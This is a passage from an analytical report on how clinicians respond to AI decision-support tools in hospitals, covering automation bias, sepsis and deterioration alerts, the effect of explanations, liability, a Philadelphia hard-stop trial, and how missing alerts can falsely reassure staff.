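The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by almost four times as much as the standard ones raised it. On these figures, if more than about one prediction in five were as bad as the biased model's, clinicians who were not shown explanations would be more accurate without the software. Sepsis alerts are wrong far more often, but clinicians also expect them to be wrong, so that ratio does not apply directly to them.

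The explanations should have made the bias visible, because some heatmaps highlighted features with no bearing on the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Yet clinicians who saw the explanations recovered only 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, with a confidence interval from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The study therefore found no reliable benefit, though it cannot rule out one that would undo more than half of the harm.

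The written cases also made it harder to catch the software's errors. Clinicians could not listen to the patient's chest or ask when the cough had started, so they had little information that the software lacked.

### Unsafe advice in a simulated intensive care unit

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, used more realistic conditions. They put 38 intensive care physicians, one at a time, in a mock ward in London with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis and chose hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw an AI recommendation and could change their doses.

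The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. Four were safe, and two were extreme under- or overdoses. After each case, the researchers asked whether the physician would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically.

Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract reports 92% for unsafe recommendations, but that includes physicians who asked for a senior opinion instead of stopping the recommendation. A senior colleague would probably have stopped it, if one had been available.

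These results are encouraging for advisory alerts. The physicians let through 71% of safe recommendations and only 17% of unsafe ones, so about 89% of the recommendations they let through were safe, compared with 67% of all recommendations. If only one recommendation in five had been safe, which is closer to the accuracy of a sepsis alert, about 51% of those let through at the same rates would have been safe.

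Real alerts are harder to judge, however. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated how often doctors would stop bad advice, because they made the unsafe doses extreme. The doctors also had no time pressure, with about seven minutes planned for each patient.

Eye-tracking glasses gave usable data for 19 of the physicians, who looked at the AI screen 37% more when the advice was unsafe. But they did not look more at the explanations, and they did not go back to the monitor or the chart to investigate. They had already examined the patient and committed to a dose, so they probably caught the errors by seeing that the recommendation was far from their own. If so, they judged independently because they had already made a decision, which a nurse who first learns of a problem from an alert has not done.

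Colleagues can also weaken clinicians' independent judgement. In one unsafe case per physician, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to talk the physician out of stopping the recommendation. This had no effect in 95% of cases, but two junior doctors changed their minds and let the unsafe recommendation stand.

### Accepting part of a recommendation

Clinicians can also accept some of the advice and reject the rest. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while deciding on treatment for real sepsis cases, including three with AI recommendations. These came from the AI Clinician, a published model that proposes fluid and vasopressor doses for the next four hours.

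Seven clinicians ignored the model throughout, and two accepted at least part of every recommendation. Three either accepted a recommendation in full or rejected it, depending on how sure they felt. The remaining twelve did what the researchers call negotiating. One agreed that the patient might need a vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and wait a couple of hours. Another had already decided to give fluids and was glad to let the model suggest how much. But these twelve still ignored the model completely in half of their decisions.

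Negotiation can produce a treatment that neither the model nor an unaided doctor would have chosen, even though it looks like independent judgement because the clinician weighs each part of the advice against the patient's condition. Without AI, 63% of decisions matched what most of the senior doctors in the study chose. With AI, that fell to 50%, and only 6 of the 36 decisions that departed from the senior doctors' choice fully matched the model. The pattern was not statistically significant. If it is real, nobody knows whether partly following the model's advice helps patients, because the model's developers evaluated only complete recommendations.

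Partial acceptance is another reason to distrust override rates, because a record that shows only a response or an override cannot capture it. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues for moving beyond acceptance and reliance as measures of decision support, because they often fail to show when the software is useful.

### Trials with newer AI models

Recent trials usually test a large language model, which writes out a diagnosis and an argument for it, whereas older tools mostly returned a category or a probability. The newer advice is right more often, and doctors have started to benefit from it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without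 access. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% to 85% with AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that meta-analyses published in 2026 also found better average performance with AI on several diagnostic measures, though results varied widely between studies and the risk of publication bias was substantial.

Wrong AI advice can impair diagnostic reasoning even in physicians trained to use AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations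 for three of the cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

That difference is an average over all six cases. If the three sound recommendations worked equally well in both groups, the loss on the three flawed ones was about 28 points. Using the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants used it. Their training and their freedom to ignore the advice were not enough to prevent the loss.

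A doctor who makes the same mistake as an AI might have made it unaided, so shared mistakes are not always automation bias. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant ran live during every consultation, but the doctors could see it in only some of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time if they could see the assistant and 39% of the time if they could not. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant.

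Reporting only the 56% figure would have made doctors look far more gullible than they were. The assistant also raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's top three diagnoses included the correct one, from 62% to 75%. One of the study's three authors is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

Evidence from real clinics is scarcer and more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment with those of physicians who did not. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, which suggests that the physicians were not copying the AI. But the comparison does not show what they would have done if the assessment had been wrong.

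As models improve, clinicians' independent judgement may start to make decisions worse. An essay in JAMA, summarised by Medical Economics, argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms doctors alone, it also outperforms doctors working with AI. A doctor who overrules such a system will be wrong more often than right. Hospital sepsis alerts do not meet that condition, because most of them are false.

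### Explaining the model and showing the evidence

Many developers and regulators hope that explanations will allow clinicians to review software's advice independently. The experiments provide little evidence that the usual kinds of explanation do this. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI prediction. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5%, but the further gain was not significant.

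In the sepsis study by Sivaraman and colleagues, clinicians found the AI more useful when it showed which measurements had influenced its recommendation, and said this gave them more confidence. Their choices fully matched the recommendation about 42% of the time with or without an explanation, compared with the 33% expected by coincidence if they had not seen the recommendation. Since the explanations did not change how often clinicians followed the AI, their added confidence is not a sign that they reviewed its recommendations better.

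An explanation of a model's score describes how the software reached it. From a message such as "Score 71, driven mainly by breathing rate", a nurse can learn why the score is high, but not whether the patient is ill. If someone had typed a breathing rate of 32 instead of 22, the explanation would be accurate but the alert would be wrong. "Breathing rate 32 at 14:10, up from 18 at 10:00" is evidence about the patient, and the nurse can find the mistake by counting the breaths again.

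Eleven of the 24 clinicians in the sepsis study said they would want to gather evidence of this kind. One would have settled a disagreement with the AI by raising the patient's legs to see how the circulation responded, and by using ultrasound. Another said a bedside test would give better data than anything the algorithm had.

Software can supply evidence without recommending a decision. Clinicians in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), another study of sepsis decisions, suggested that it could predict whether a patient would respond to fluids and leave the choice of treatment to them. They thought such cues would help where practice varies between doctors, but did not expect them to change decisions that guidelines and hospital policy already dictated.

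Evidence that only looks relevant can also mislead clinicians. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer written questions, first alone and then with an AI answer and passages from its sources. The physicians judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer before deciding whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The results differed sharply depending on how they had judged the passages.

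| | At least one passage seemed to support the AI | No passage seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Checking the sources helped when physicians saw that the sources did not support the AI's answer. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, most physicians gave up a correct one. A passage can discuss the right disease and drug without answering the question.

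The second row of the table covers only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the passages at random. Physicians who were already losing confidence in their own answer may have read the passages more generously. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a citation as a safeguard. Having the nurse repeat a measurement is a stronger check because it does not depend on what the software displays.

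### Ignoring many alerts and trusting a few

The same clinician can show both alert fatigue and automation bias, although the two seem to be opposites. The 38 physicians in the London simulation stopped more than a quarter of the safe recommendations and let through a sixth of the unsafe ones. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) likewise found physicians trusting wrong outputs and distrusting correct ones.

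Both errors can come from judging an alert by its plausibility, without checking the patient. Suppose a nurse dismisses nine deterioration alerts about patients she has looked after all week. The tenth alert is for possible sepsis in a breathless man who has just arrived. She does not know him and the alert fits what she sees, so she accepts it. He is given fluids for sepsis, and nobody considers heart failure until the fluids have made his breathing worse. She had dismissed the earlier alerts because she knew those patients, so dismissing them did not make her sceptical of an alert about a new patient.

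One clinician in the study by Sivaraman and colleagues followed the AI on a case that left them "ambivalent" but flatly rejected its vasopressor dose in another. Deferring when unsure is reasonable if the software is good at hard cases, but it also means clinicians scrutinise the advice least when they are least able to notice it is wrong.

Remedies for one error can therefore worsen the other. Suppose 20 of 100 alerts are correct, and a nurse acts on 10 of those and on 16 of the 80 wrong ones. Two changes might shift these numbers without helping the nurse tell correct alerts from wrong ones. A more forceful message might raise them to 16 and 40, so the nurse would act on six more correct alerts, but 24 more patients would receive attention or treatment they did not need. A general warning that the software is often wrong might lower them to 5 and 8, so eight fewer patients would receive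 unnecessary attention or treatment, but the nurse would miss five more correct alerts.

Giving clinicians information about the particular case can, in principle, reduce both distrust of correct outputs and trust in wrong ones. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, physicians distrusted 37 correct outputs from a model that only reasoned about the case, but 5 from a version that also used tools whose results they could verify. Cases of trusting a wrong output fell from 67 to 49, so over-trust remained much more common than distrust of correct outputs.

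In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, and planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating from three other language models, shown with a red, amber or green light. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

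The gain is useful, but some of it may come from physicians trusting the light instead of the recommendation, which would not make their judgement more independent. The method also fails when the other models make the same mistake as the first, because a green light then appears beside a wrong answer. The dermatology results suggest that doctors find wrong advice hardest to resist when something on the screen seems to support it.

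## When a suggestion works as an order

A clinician who has examined the patient and doubts an alert can prevent a mistake only if they are free to act on that doubt. Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, could do so only by refusing an instruction.

### Adam Hart and the dialysis patient

Hart described the case to Scientific American. A few years earlier, he had been helping out in the emergency department and was listening to the ambulance crew's report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when a sepsis flag appeared in the hospital's software. The charge nurse, who was running the shift, told him to take the woman straight to a room, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

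When Hart examined the woman, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys could not clear extra fluid well, so a large infusion might end up in her lungs. He said this to the charge nurse, who told him to give the fluids anyway because of the alert. Hart refused. A doctor who had overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

The hospital would not comment on the case. Its spokesperson said AI is a tool that "supports, not supersedes, the expertise and judgment of our care teams".

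The software only displayed a flag, so the alert was advisory by design. But the department's protocol linked sepsis flags to fluids, and once the charge nurse applied the protocol to this patient, the flag reached Hart as an order from a senior colleague. The order did not convey how uncertain the flag was. Most sepsis flags are false, and although this woman's low blood pressure made sepsis more likely, the flag was still only a reason to suspect it.

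The sepsis flag may well have been right, because a dialysis catheter leads into a large vein and can let bacteria into the blood. But the usual treatment can be dangerous even for a patient who has sepsis, so a more accurate model would not necessarily have prevented the dispute.

Hart knew about the catheter but had less authority than the charge nurse. The protocol included no way to settle their disagreement, and the doctor became involved only because the doctor happened to be within earshot. A hospital could truthfully say that a clinician was in the loop at every stage, but the clinician who had examined the patient had to defy an instruction in order to protect her.

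All of this comes from Hart's account. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) records the same case, but it relies on the magazine's report and uses its publication date because nobody had given a date for the event. Nobody can know whether the fluids would have harmed the woman. Doctors give fluids to some dialysis patients with sepsis, and untreated low blood pressure is also dangerous. The case is better evidence of how an alert can affect staff than of what would have happened to the patient.

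### What makes an advisory alert binding

An alert can become binding through a compulsory response protocol, a compliance target, a requirement to justify overrides, or fear of liability. None of these is part of the software, so a hospital that checks only the wording on the screen will miss them.

Hospital protocols save time in an emergency and give a junior nurse backing for waking a doctor at night. But they cause problems when they specify a treatment that the person at the bedside may not vary. If staff have to give that treatment after every alert, the result is the same as if the software had ordered it.

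Staff may comply even when nobody threatens to penalize them. Hart's objection at first came across as defiance, although he based it on his examination of the patient. Melissa Beebe, the UC Davis nurse who doubted the BioButton, felt that nurses who questioned it came to be seen as resistant to technology. Neither account shows how common this is, but a nurse who expects that reaction has a reason not to question a doubtful alert.

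Compliance targets give hospitals a reason to write strict protocols. American hospitals report how often they meet SEP-1, the federal sepsis measure, and a case passes only if staff complete every required step on time. For a patient with low blood pressure, one of those steps is normally giving 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight, or 2.1 litres for a 70-kilogram patient. The measure now accepts a smaller volume if a doctor or another prescriber records the amount and the reason. A bedside nurse usually can't prescribe, so a nurse with Hart's objection would still need to find a prescriber.

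Nothing in Hart's account shows that the charge nurse was thinking about SEP-1. Such targets may plausibly make staff less willing to depart from a sepsis alert, but this case does not establish that they do. The exception for smaller volumes also shows that a target can allow different treatment for different patients.

Requiring clinicians to justify an override discourages overrides by making disagreement more trouble than agreement. Typing a reason takes only a few seconds, but the time adds up over twenty alerts. It also leaves a record under the clinician's name. That record can help a hospital learn which alerts are wrong and protect a clinician who had a good reason, but it can look bad if the patient later deteriorates. The best evidence that such obstacles change behaviour comes from a trial in Philadelphia, where clinicians had to phone a pharmacist or enter a specific reason to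 get past an alert. They abandoned far more orders than a control group did, including some that their patients needed.

### How jurors judge a clinician who disagrees

Fear of liability is harder to observe, because clinicians rarely record it as the reason for a decision. Wells and Park (2026) found in *AI Comes for Nursing* that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested AI tools without guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes an error. A nurse in that position has to guess how a manager or a court would view an override.

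Experiments with members of the public give some idea of how a court might judge a doctor who accepts or rejects an AI's advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults a written case in which an AI system recommended a treatment, a doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended something unusual, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not protect the doctor in a similar way.

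The first of those findings is the relevant one for sepsis alerts, because their protocols usually call for standard care. A clinician who departs from both the software's advice and the usual treatment is in the weakest position if the patient does badly. Hart was in that position, even though he had a specific medical reason for refusing.

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) tested a different kind of disagreement in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. Mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. They were more likely to side with the patient if the AI had flagged the abnormality than if it had also missed it. Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong weakened this effect.

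By the same reasoning, a nurse who dismissed a correct sepsis alert would look worse than one who never received an alert, even if the patient's condition and the nurse's examination were the same. The nurse's lawyer could point out that most such alerts are false, but that defence works only if the hospital has measured its false alarm rate and the jury hears about it.

Both experiments used short written cases rather than a trial with witnesses. They also measured what jurors think, not what clinicians fear, and a nurse may worry more about losing a job than about a lawsuit. Even so, the results suggest that it is not irrational for clinicians to follow an alert to protect themselves. If the hospital wants them to use their own judgement, it has to make doing so less risky for them.

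### Contracts and laws on overriding an alert

A hospital, a union contract or a law could give staff an explicit right to disregard an alert. The rules in the cases so far do not. Beebe's union contract at UC Davis gave nurses a right to talks before the BioButton arrived, but that right does not cover what a nurse may do when an alert seems wrong during a shift.

The EU's AI Act goes further. It requires developers to make an override possible, and Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The authority requirement would have mattered in Nevada. Hart was competent to see the problem, and nothing in the software stopped him from ignoring the flag, but the charge nurse outranked him. The Act does not explicitly prohibit employers from disciplining a nurse for overriding an alert.

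Hospitals also write their own policies. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, worked with its lawyers on a guideline for its deterioration alerts, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The guideline states that AI tools should supplement physicians' own assessments and decisions, not replace them. The Nevada hospital said much the same after Hart's case. Such a general statement does little to help a nurse unless it also covers cases where a superior disagrees. A more useful policy would let whoever has examined the patient pause a treatment prompted by an alert, and would require a doctor to decide within minutes.

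### The hard-stop trial in Philadelphia

When an alert openly blocks an order, researchers can at least measure the block's effects. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a randomised trial that they and their colleagues began at two Philadelphia hospitals in August 2006 and published in 2010. It concerned the blood thinner warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together make serious bleeding much more likely. In a news release from Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, Strom called this one of the very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter. The pair was therefore a good candidate for a block.

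The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, most of them resident doctors, to one of two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk, which was the hospitals' existing practice. Clinicians in the other group saw a message that the order could not go through. They could get past it by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was needed to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weakened immune systems. Penn Medicine called this a "nearly hard stop" because getting around it was deliberately inconvenient.

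The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the blocked group. In the control group, the software recorded 148 occasions when the alert would have appeared, and clinicians did not reorder the drug after 20 of them (13.5%). The block had a large effect, though clinicians still reordered the drug after more than four in ten alerts. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, so even a nearly hard stop may become less effective as clinicians get used to it.

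Four patients in the blocked group did not get treatment they needed on time:

- One received the antibiotic three days late.
- One, who was critically ill, did not get the antibiotic as a preventive treatment.
- One received warfarin a day late.
- One received warfarin three days late.

The ethics board that oversaw the trial judged these consequences serious enough to stop it early. Nobody found an infection or a blood clot in the four patients' records that the delays could have caused. The board had originally questioned whether it was ethical to leave the control group without the block, because its members were so sure the block would work.

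The blocked group's alerts concerned 52 patients, about one in 13 of whom had a delay or an omission. It is unknown whether the block prevented more harm than it caused, because the researchers had not reviewed the records of patients who received both drugs to see how many had bled. Their main measure did not show this either, because giving up on a drug that the patient needed counted as a desirable response.

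The alert's wording was part of the problem. It instructed anyone ordering warfarin to discontinue the antibiotic first, with an exception for patients who urgently needed the antibiotic but none for those who urgently needed warfarin, and two of the four patients went without warfarin. Better wording might have helped them, but the software would still have had no information about how badly a particular patient needed the drugs, even though it was right about the interaction. After the trial, Penn's hospitals still relied on a pharmacist's call, and about 300 patients a year received both drugs, in some cases for good reason.

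At another academic centre, clinicians wrongly overrode most alerts for drug pairs that experts had designated for hard stops. This is a strong argument for blocking some orders, and the Philadelphia trial does not refute it. However, the trial shows that clinicians need a quick way past a block for exceptional patients, and that someone has to check what happens to the patients whose orders it stops.

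### Automatic calls at 11 New Jersey hospitals

RWJBarnabas Health used an alert to send people to the patient. It announced the results in July 2026, when the journal NEJM AI published a study of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 of its hospitals (RWJBarnabas Health, 2026). *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026) lists the hospitals as two large academic centres, six community teaching hospitals and three community hospitals without teaching programmes.

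The hospitals used the Epic Deterioration Index, the same model Stanford used, with a top risk band that began at about 60. When a patient's score reached that band, the system texted the rapid response team the main reason for the alert. The hospitals alerted the team rather than the bedside nurse to limit paperwork and avoid delays. In *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, Pennic (2026) reports that the software withheld the message for patients already receiving intensive or comfort care, and for those who had triggered a rapid response or a sepsis alert in the previous six hours.

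| High-risk patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays with a rapid response team activation | 25.3% | 37.5% |
| Deaths in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |

Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. After adjustment for differences in patients' risk, the odds of death were 18% lower.

More than six in ten high-risk stays still had no team activation after the change. The exemptions probably account for part of this, but it also seems that a message did not always lead to a formal activation. If so, the design is less automatic than the one in Seoul, where the text itself activates the team.

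The researchers compared patients treated before and after the system arrived, so they cannot separate the effect of the alerts from that of the many other changes at these hospitals over the same period. The hospitals trained staff and added alerts within the patient record. Andy Anderson, a co-author and the group's chief medical officer, told Southwick (2026) in *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker* that they also standardised the rapid response teams and made sure that a full team was available at all hours, which could save lives without any software. The group was also still moving its hospitals onto Epic's record system in 2024, the year the alerts went live everywhere.

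The patients may have changed too. Without adjustment, the fall from 23.1% to 18.6% is a 24% reduction in the odds of death. After adjustment, the reduction is 18%, which implies that some of the apparent improvement came from patients being at lower risk to begin with. Adjustment can remove only the differences the researchers measured. For example, if nurses took readings more often once the alerts were running, they might have caught brief spikes in patients who were not very ill. Those patients would then have joined the high-risk group and lowered its death rate even if care had not improved.

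The additional team visits are unlikely to explain the whole result. An 18% reduction in the odds of death would lower the death rate from 23.1% to about 19.8%, or 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk stays. Team activations rose by 12.2 per 100 stays, so more than one in four of the additional activations would have had to save a life to account for the whole reduction. This rough calculation leaves out any benefit from teams arriving earlier for patients they would have seen anyway, but the other changes probably still contributed something.

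The researchers think the lower mortality probably came from a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and the automatic messages. Stephen O'Mahony, the senior author, credited the "partnership around the algorithm" rather than the algorithm itself. They call for research into which features of a rapid response team help it rescue patients. Pennic went well beyond their claims by writing that the study "proved" that the automatic messages drove the reduction. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) describes only an association, which is all the design can support. The study is good evidence that a programme with automatic calls can be associated with fewer deaths, but it does not show that automating the calls caused the reduction.

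### Compelling an assessment or a treatment

The alert in Philadelphia interfered with treatment itself, while the one in New Jersey only brought clinicians to the patient. An unnecessary assessment takes some staff time, but clinicians can still leave the patient's treatment unchanged. By the time a treatment turns out to be unnecessary, the patient has already received it. Blocking an order is similar to compelling a treatment because a mistake directly affects the patient, who goes without a needed drug until someone gets past the block.

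Hart was instructed both to examine the patient and to give her fluids. He did not object to taking the woman straight to a room and checking her vital signs. While examining her, he noticed the catheter, which gave him the information he needed to question the instruction to give fluids.

On the ward of 100 patients, a rule that staff must assess everyone flagged would lead to 26 assessments, after which clinicians could decide whom to treat. In the better case described earlier, they recognise 7 of the 8 patients who will deteriorate and wrongly treat 4 of the other 18. The assessments would then take time but spare 14 patients unnecessary treatment. Under a rule that staff must treat everyone flagged, clinicians could not choose whom to treat.

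In some emergencies, such as a cardiac arrest, staff should start treatment without waiting for a detailed assessment. A sepsis score is a much weaker basis for compulsory treatment, because it is a prediction that is usually mistaken, whereas staff at the bedside of a patient in cardiac arrest can see what is wrong.

Compulsory assessments also take up nurses' time. Elven Mitchell, the intensive care nurse who estimated that about half of the alerts at Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Modesto, California, were false, also serves on the hospital's rapid response team. Mitchell says the policy of evaluating every alert pulls nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser replied to Scientific American that the tools support clinicians, that care teams still make the decisions, and that it tests the systems rigorously and monitors them continuously.

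Mitchell and Kaiser could both be right. The nurses still decide how to treat the patient, but they have lost some control over whom to see next, which is also a clinical judgement. To follow the policy, a nurse might leave a patient with worsening breathing to evaluate a flagged patient who looks well. The delay may harm the first patient, but that harm would not appear in the flagged patient's record.

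The estimate that half of the alerts are false comes from only one nurse, but that rate would be far better than the sepsis models' rate. The smaller the share of correct alerts, the more time compulsory evaluations take for each patient they help. At the nine Mass General Brigham hospitals, a threshold of 9 would have flagged about 250 patients a day, or 28 per hospital. If each evaluation took 15 minutes, each hospital would spend seven hours a day on them, not counting repeat alerts. The higher threshold would have flagged about 12 patients per hospital, which would take three hours. A hospital with staff set aside for this might accept either figure, but on a ward already short of nurses, those hours would be taken from other patients' care.

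The Kaiser example therefore weakens the case for compulsory assessment but does not refute it. RWJBarnabas reduced the burden by withholding messages about patients a team had recently seen and by keeping a full response team available at all hours. A hospital that relies on bedside nurses could let them postpone an evaluation when another patient is in more danger, or pass it to a colleague, as long as someone sees the flagged patient within a set time. Nurses would still have to respond to every alert, but they could use what they know about the rest of the ward to decide which patient to see first.

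## Low scores and silence taken as reassurance

A nurse who has to evaluate every flagged patient has less time for the others. The nurse may also worry less about the others, assuming the software would have sent an alert if anything were wrong. False reassurance occurs when a low score or missing alert lowers concern about a patient without justifying it. It can cause omission errors, and it undermines the premise that clinicians care for unflagged patients as carefully as they would without the software.

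### What can reassure staff wrongly

Four things can reassure staff, and they differ in how much they reveal about the patient.

| What staff see | What lies behind it | Evidence that the patient is at low risk |
|---|---|---|
| A low score | The software computed a low risk from current readings | Weak or strong, depending on how many sick patients the score misses |
| No alert | The score is below the threshold, or the hospital has muted the alert | Weaker, because the score may be just below the threshold |
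| A score based on old or missing data | The software reused earlier readings or had none to use | Little, if the patient has changed since |
| A withheld prediction | The software hid an output that was likely to be wrong | None |

A missing alert is especially hard to interpret. If the threshold is 6, staff receive no alert whether a patient scores 0 or 5. Hospitals also mute some alerts. RWJBarnabas did this for patients who had recently triggered a rapid response or a sepsis alert, so some of its sickest patients triggered no new alert. A nurse who came on shift without hearing about the earlier alert could take the silence as a sign that the patient was doing well.

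Data can also be missing because the patient is so ill. In April 2023, a woman arrived at the emergency department of the Queen Elizabeth Hospital with severe back pain after three days of vomiting and diarrhoea. According to the coroner's report *Tracey Farndon*, published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, her blood pressure was so low that staff could not record it, and nobody calculated a NEWS2 score. Staff did not realise that she probably had sepsis and did not treat her for it. The inquest found that neglect contributed to her death. On NEWS2, a systolic pressure of 90 or below scores 3 points by itself, which is enough for an urgent review. The failed reading was therefore itself a warning, but software that needs a complete set of readings would have shown no score.

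### The unflagged half of the Michigan table

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), the Michigan study of the first Epic Sepsis Model, is best known for its count of false alarms, but its data also show that the absence of an alert was weak evidence that a patient did not have sepsis. The paper gives the numbers of hospitalisations, sepsis cases, alerts and missed cases, so the number of hospitalisations without an alert, with and without sepsis, can be found by subtraction.

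| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Of the 31,484 patients without an alert, 29,775 did not have sepsis, a negative predictive value of 95%. But 93% of all patients did not have sepsis, so a nurse who had never seen the software could have been almost as confident that a patient without an alert did not have it. The risk of sepsis was 6.6% among all patients and 5.4% among those without an alert.

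The negative likelihood ratio measures this change without depending on how common the condition is. It compares how often the alert stays silent for patients who have the condition and for patients who do not:

negative likelihood ratio = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity.

In Michigan, 67% of the septic patients and 83% of the others had no alert, so the ratio was 0.67 / 0.83, or about 0.81. Multiplying the odds of sepsis before the result by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. Here they fell from about 1 to 14 (2,552 to 35,903) to about 1 to 17 (1,709 to 29,775). The ratio would be 1 if silence carried no information and 0 if it ruled sepsis out.

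Some people read high negative predictive values to mean that the software catches everyone. In a magazine article, Aquino quotes a physician who took a sepsis tool's values of 93% and 97% as a sign that its makers were aiming for a model where "we are not missing anybody and no one is falling through the cracks". These figures cannot show that no one is missed, because negative predictive values are high whenever the condition is rare.

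Even the 5.4% is not quite the risk a nurse has to judge during a shift, because it applies only to patients whose score never reached the threshold during their stay. Nobody can identify those patients until the stay ends, since a patient with no alert at 3 a.m. may still trigger one at 6 a.m.

False alarms may make it harder to see that the software also misses sick patients. A nurse who sees it alert for many patients who turn out to be well could reasonably conclude that it is oversensitive and would surely alert for anyone who was really ill. The Michigan model flagged 18% of patients and still missed two-thirds of those with sepsis.

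### When a low score does justify less concern

A low score can rule out a condition if very few patients with the condition get one. A hypothetical test with 98% sensitivity and 50% specificity has a negative likelihood ratio of 0.02 / 0.50, or 0.04. The table compares this test with the two Epic models, for an average Michigan patient and for a patient whose doctor already puts the chance of sepsis at 30%.

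| | Negative likelihood ratio | A 6.6% risk falls to | A 30% risk falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Epic model, Michigan | 0.81 | 5.4% | 26% |
| Second Epic model, four health systems | 0.42 to 0.48 | 2.9% to 3.3% | 15% to 17% |
| Hypothetical rule-out test | 0.04 | 0.3% | 2% |

The ratios for the second model come from the sensitivity and specificity that Wong and colleagues measured. The absence of an alert from this model is stronger evidence against sepsis than it was with the old one, since it roughly halves the estimated risk. But at the threshold they used, the model missed 40% of septic patients, so a doctor who suspected sepsis before looking at the screen should still suspect it afterwards.

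The last column probably overstates how far the doctor's estimate should fall, because the doctor's suspicion and the software's score are based partly on the same readings, such as pulse and temperature. If the doctor has already taken a normal temperature into account, a score that is low partly because of that temperature should lower the estimate by less than the column shows.

A single low score is also weaker evidence against sepsis than a whole stay without an alert. Wong and colleagues tested how well each individual score predicted sepsis in the next 12 hours. Their figures imply a negative likelihood ratio between 0.61 and 0.81 for one score below the threshold, depending on the health system. At Michigan, at the weak end of that range, the typical patient had 93 scores. The model therefore had many chances to flag a septic patient at least once, but a nurse who glances at the screen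 sees only one score.

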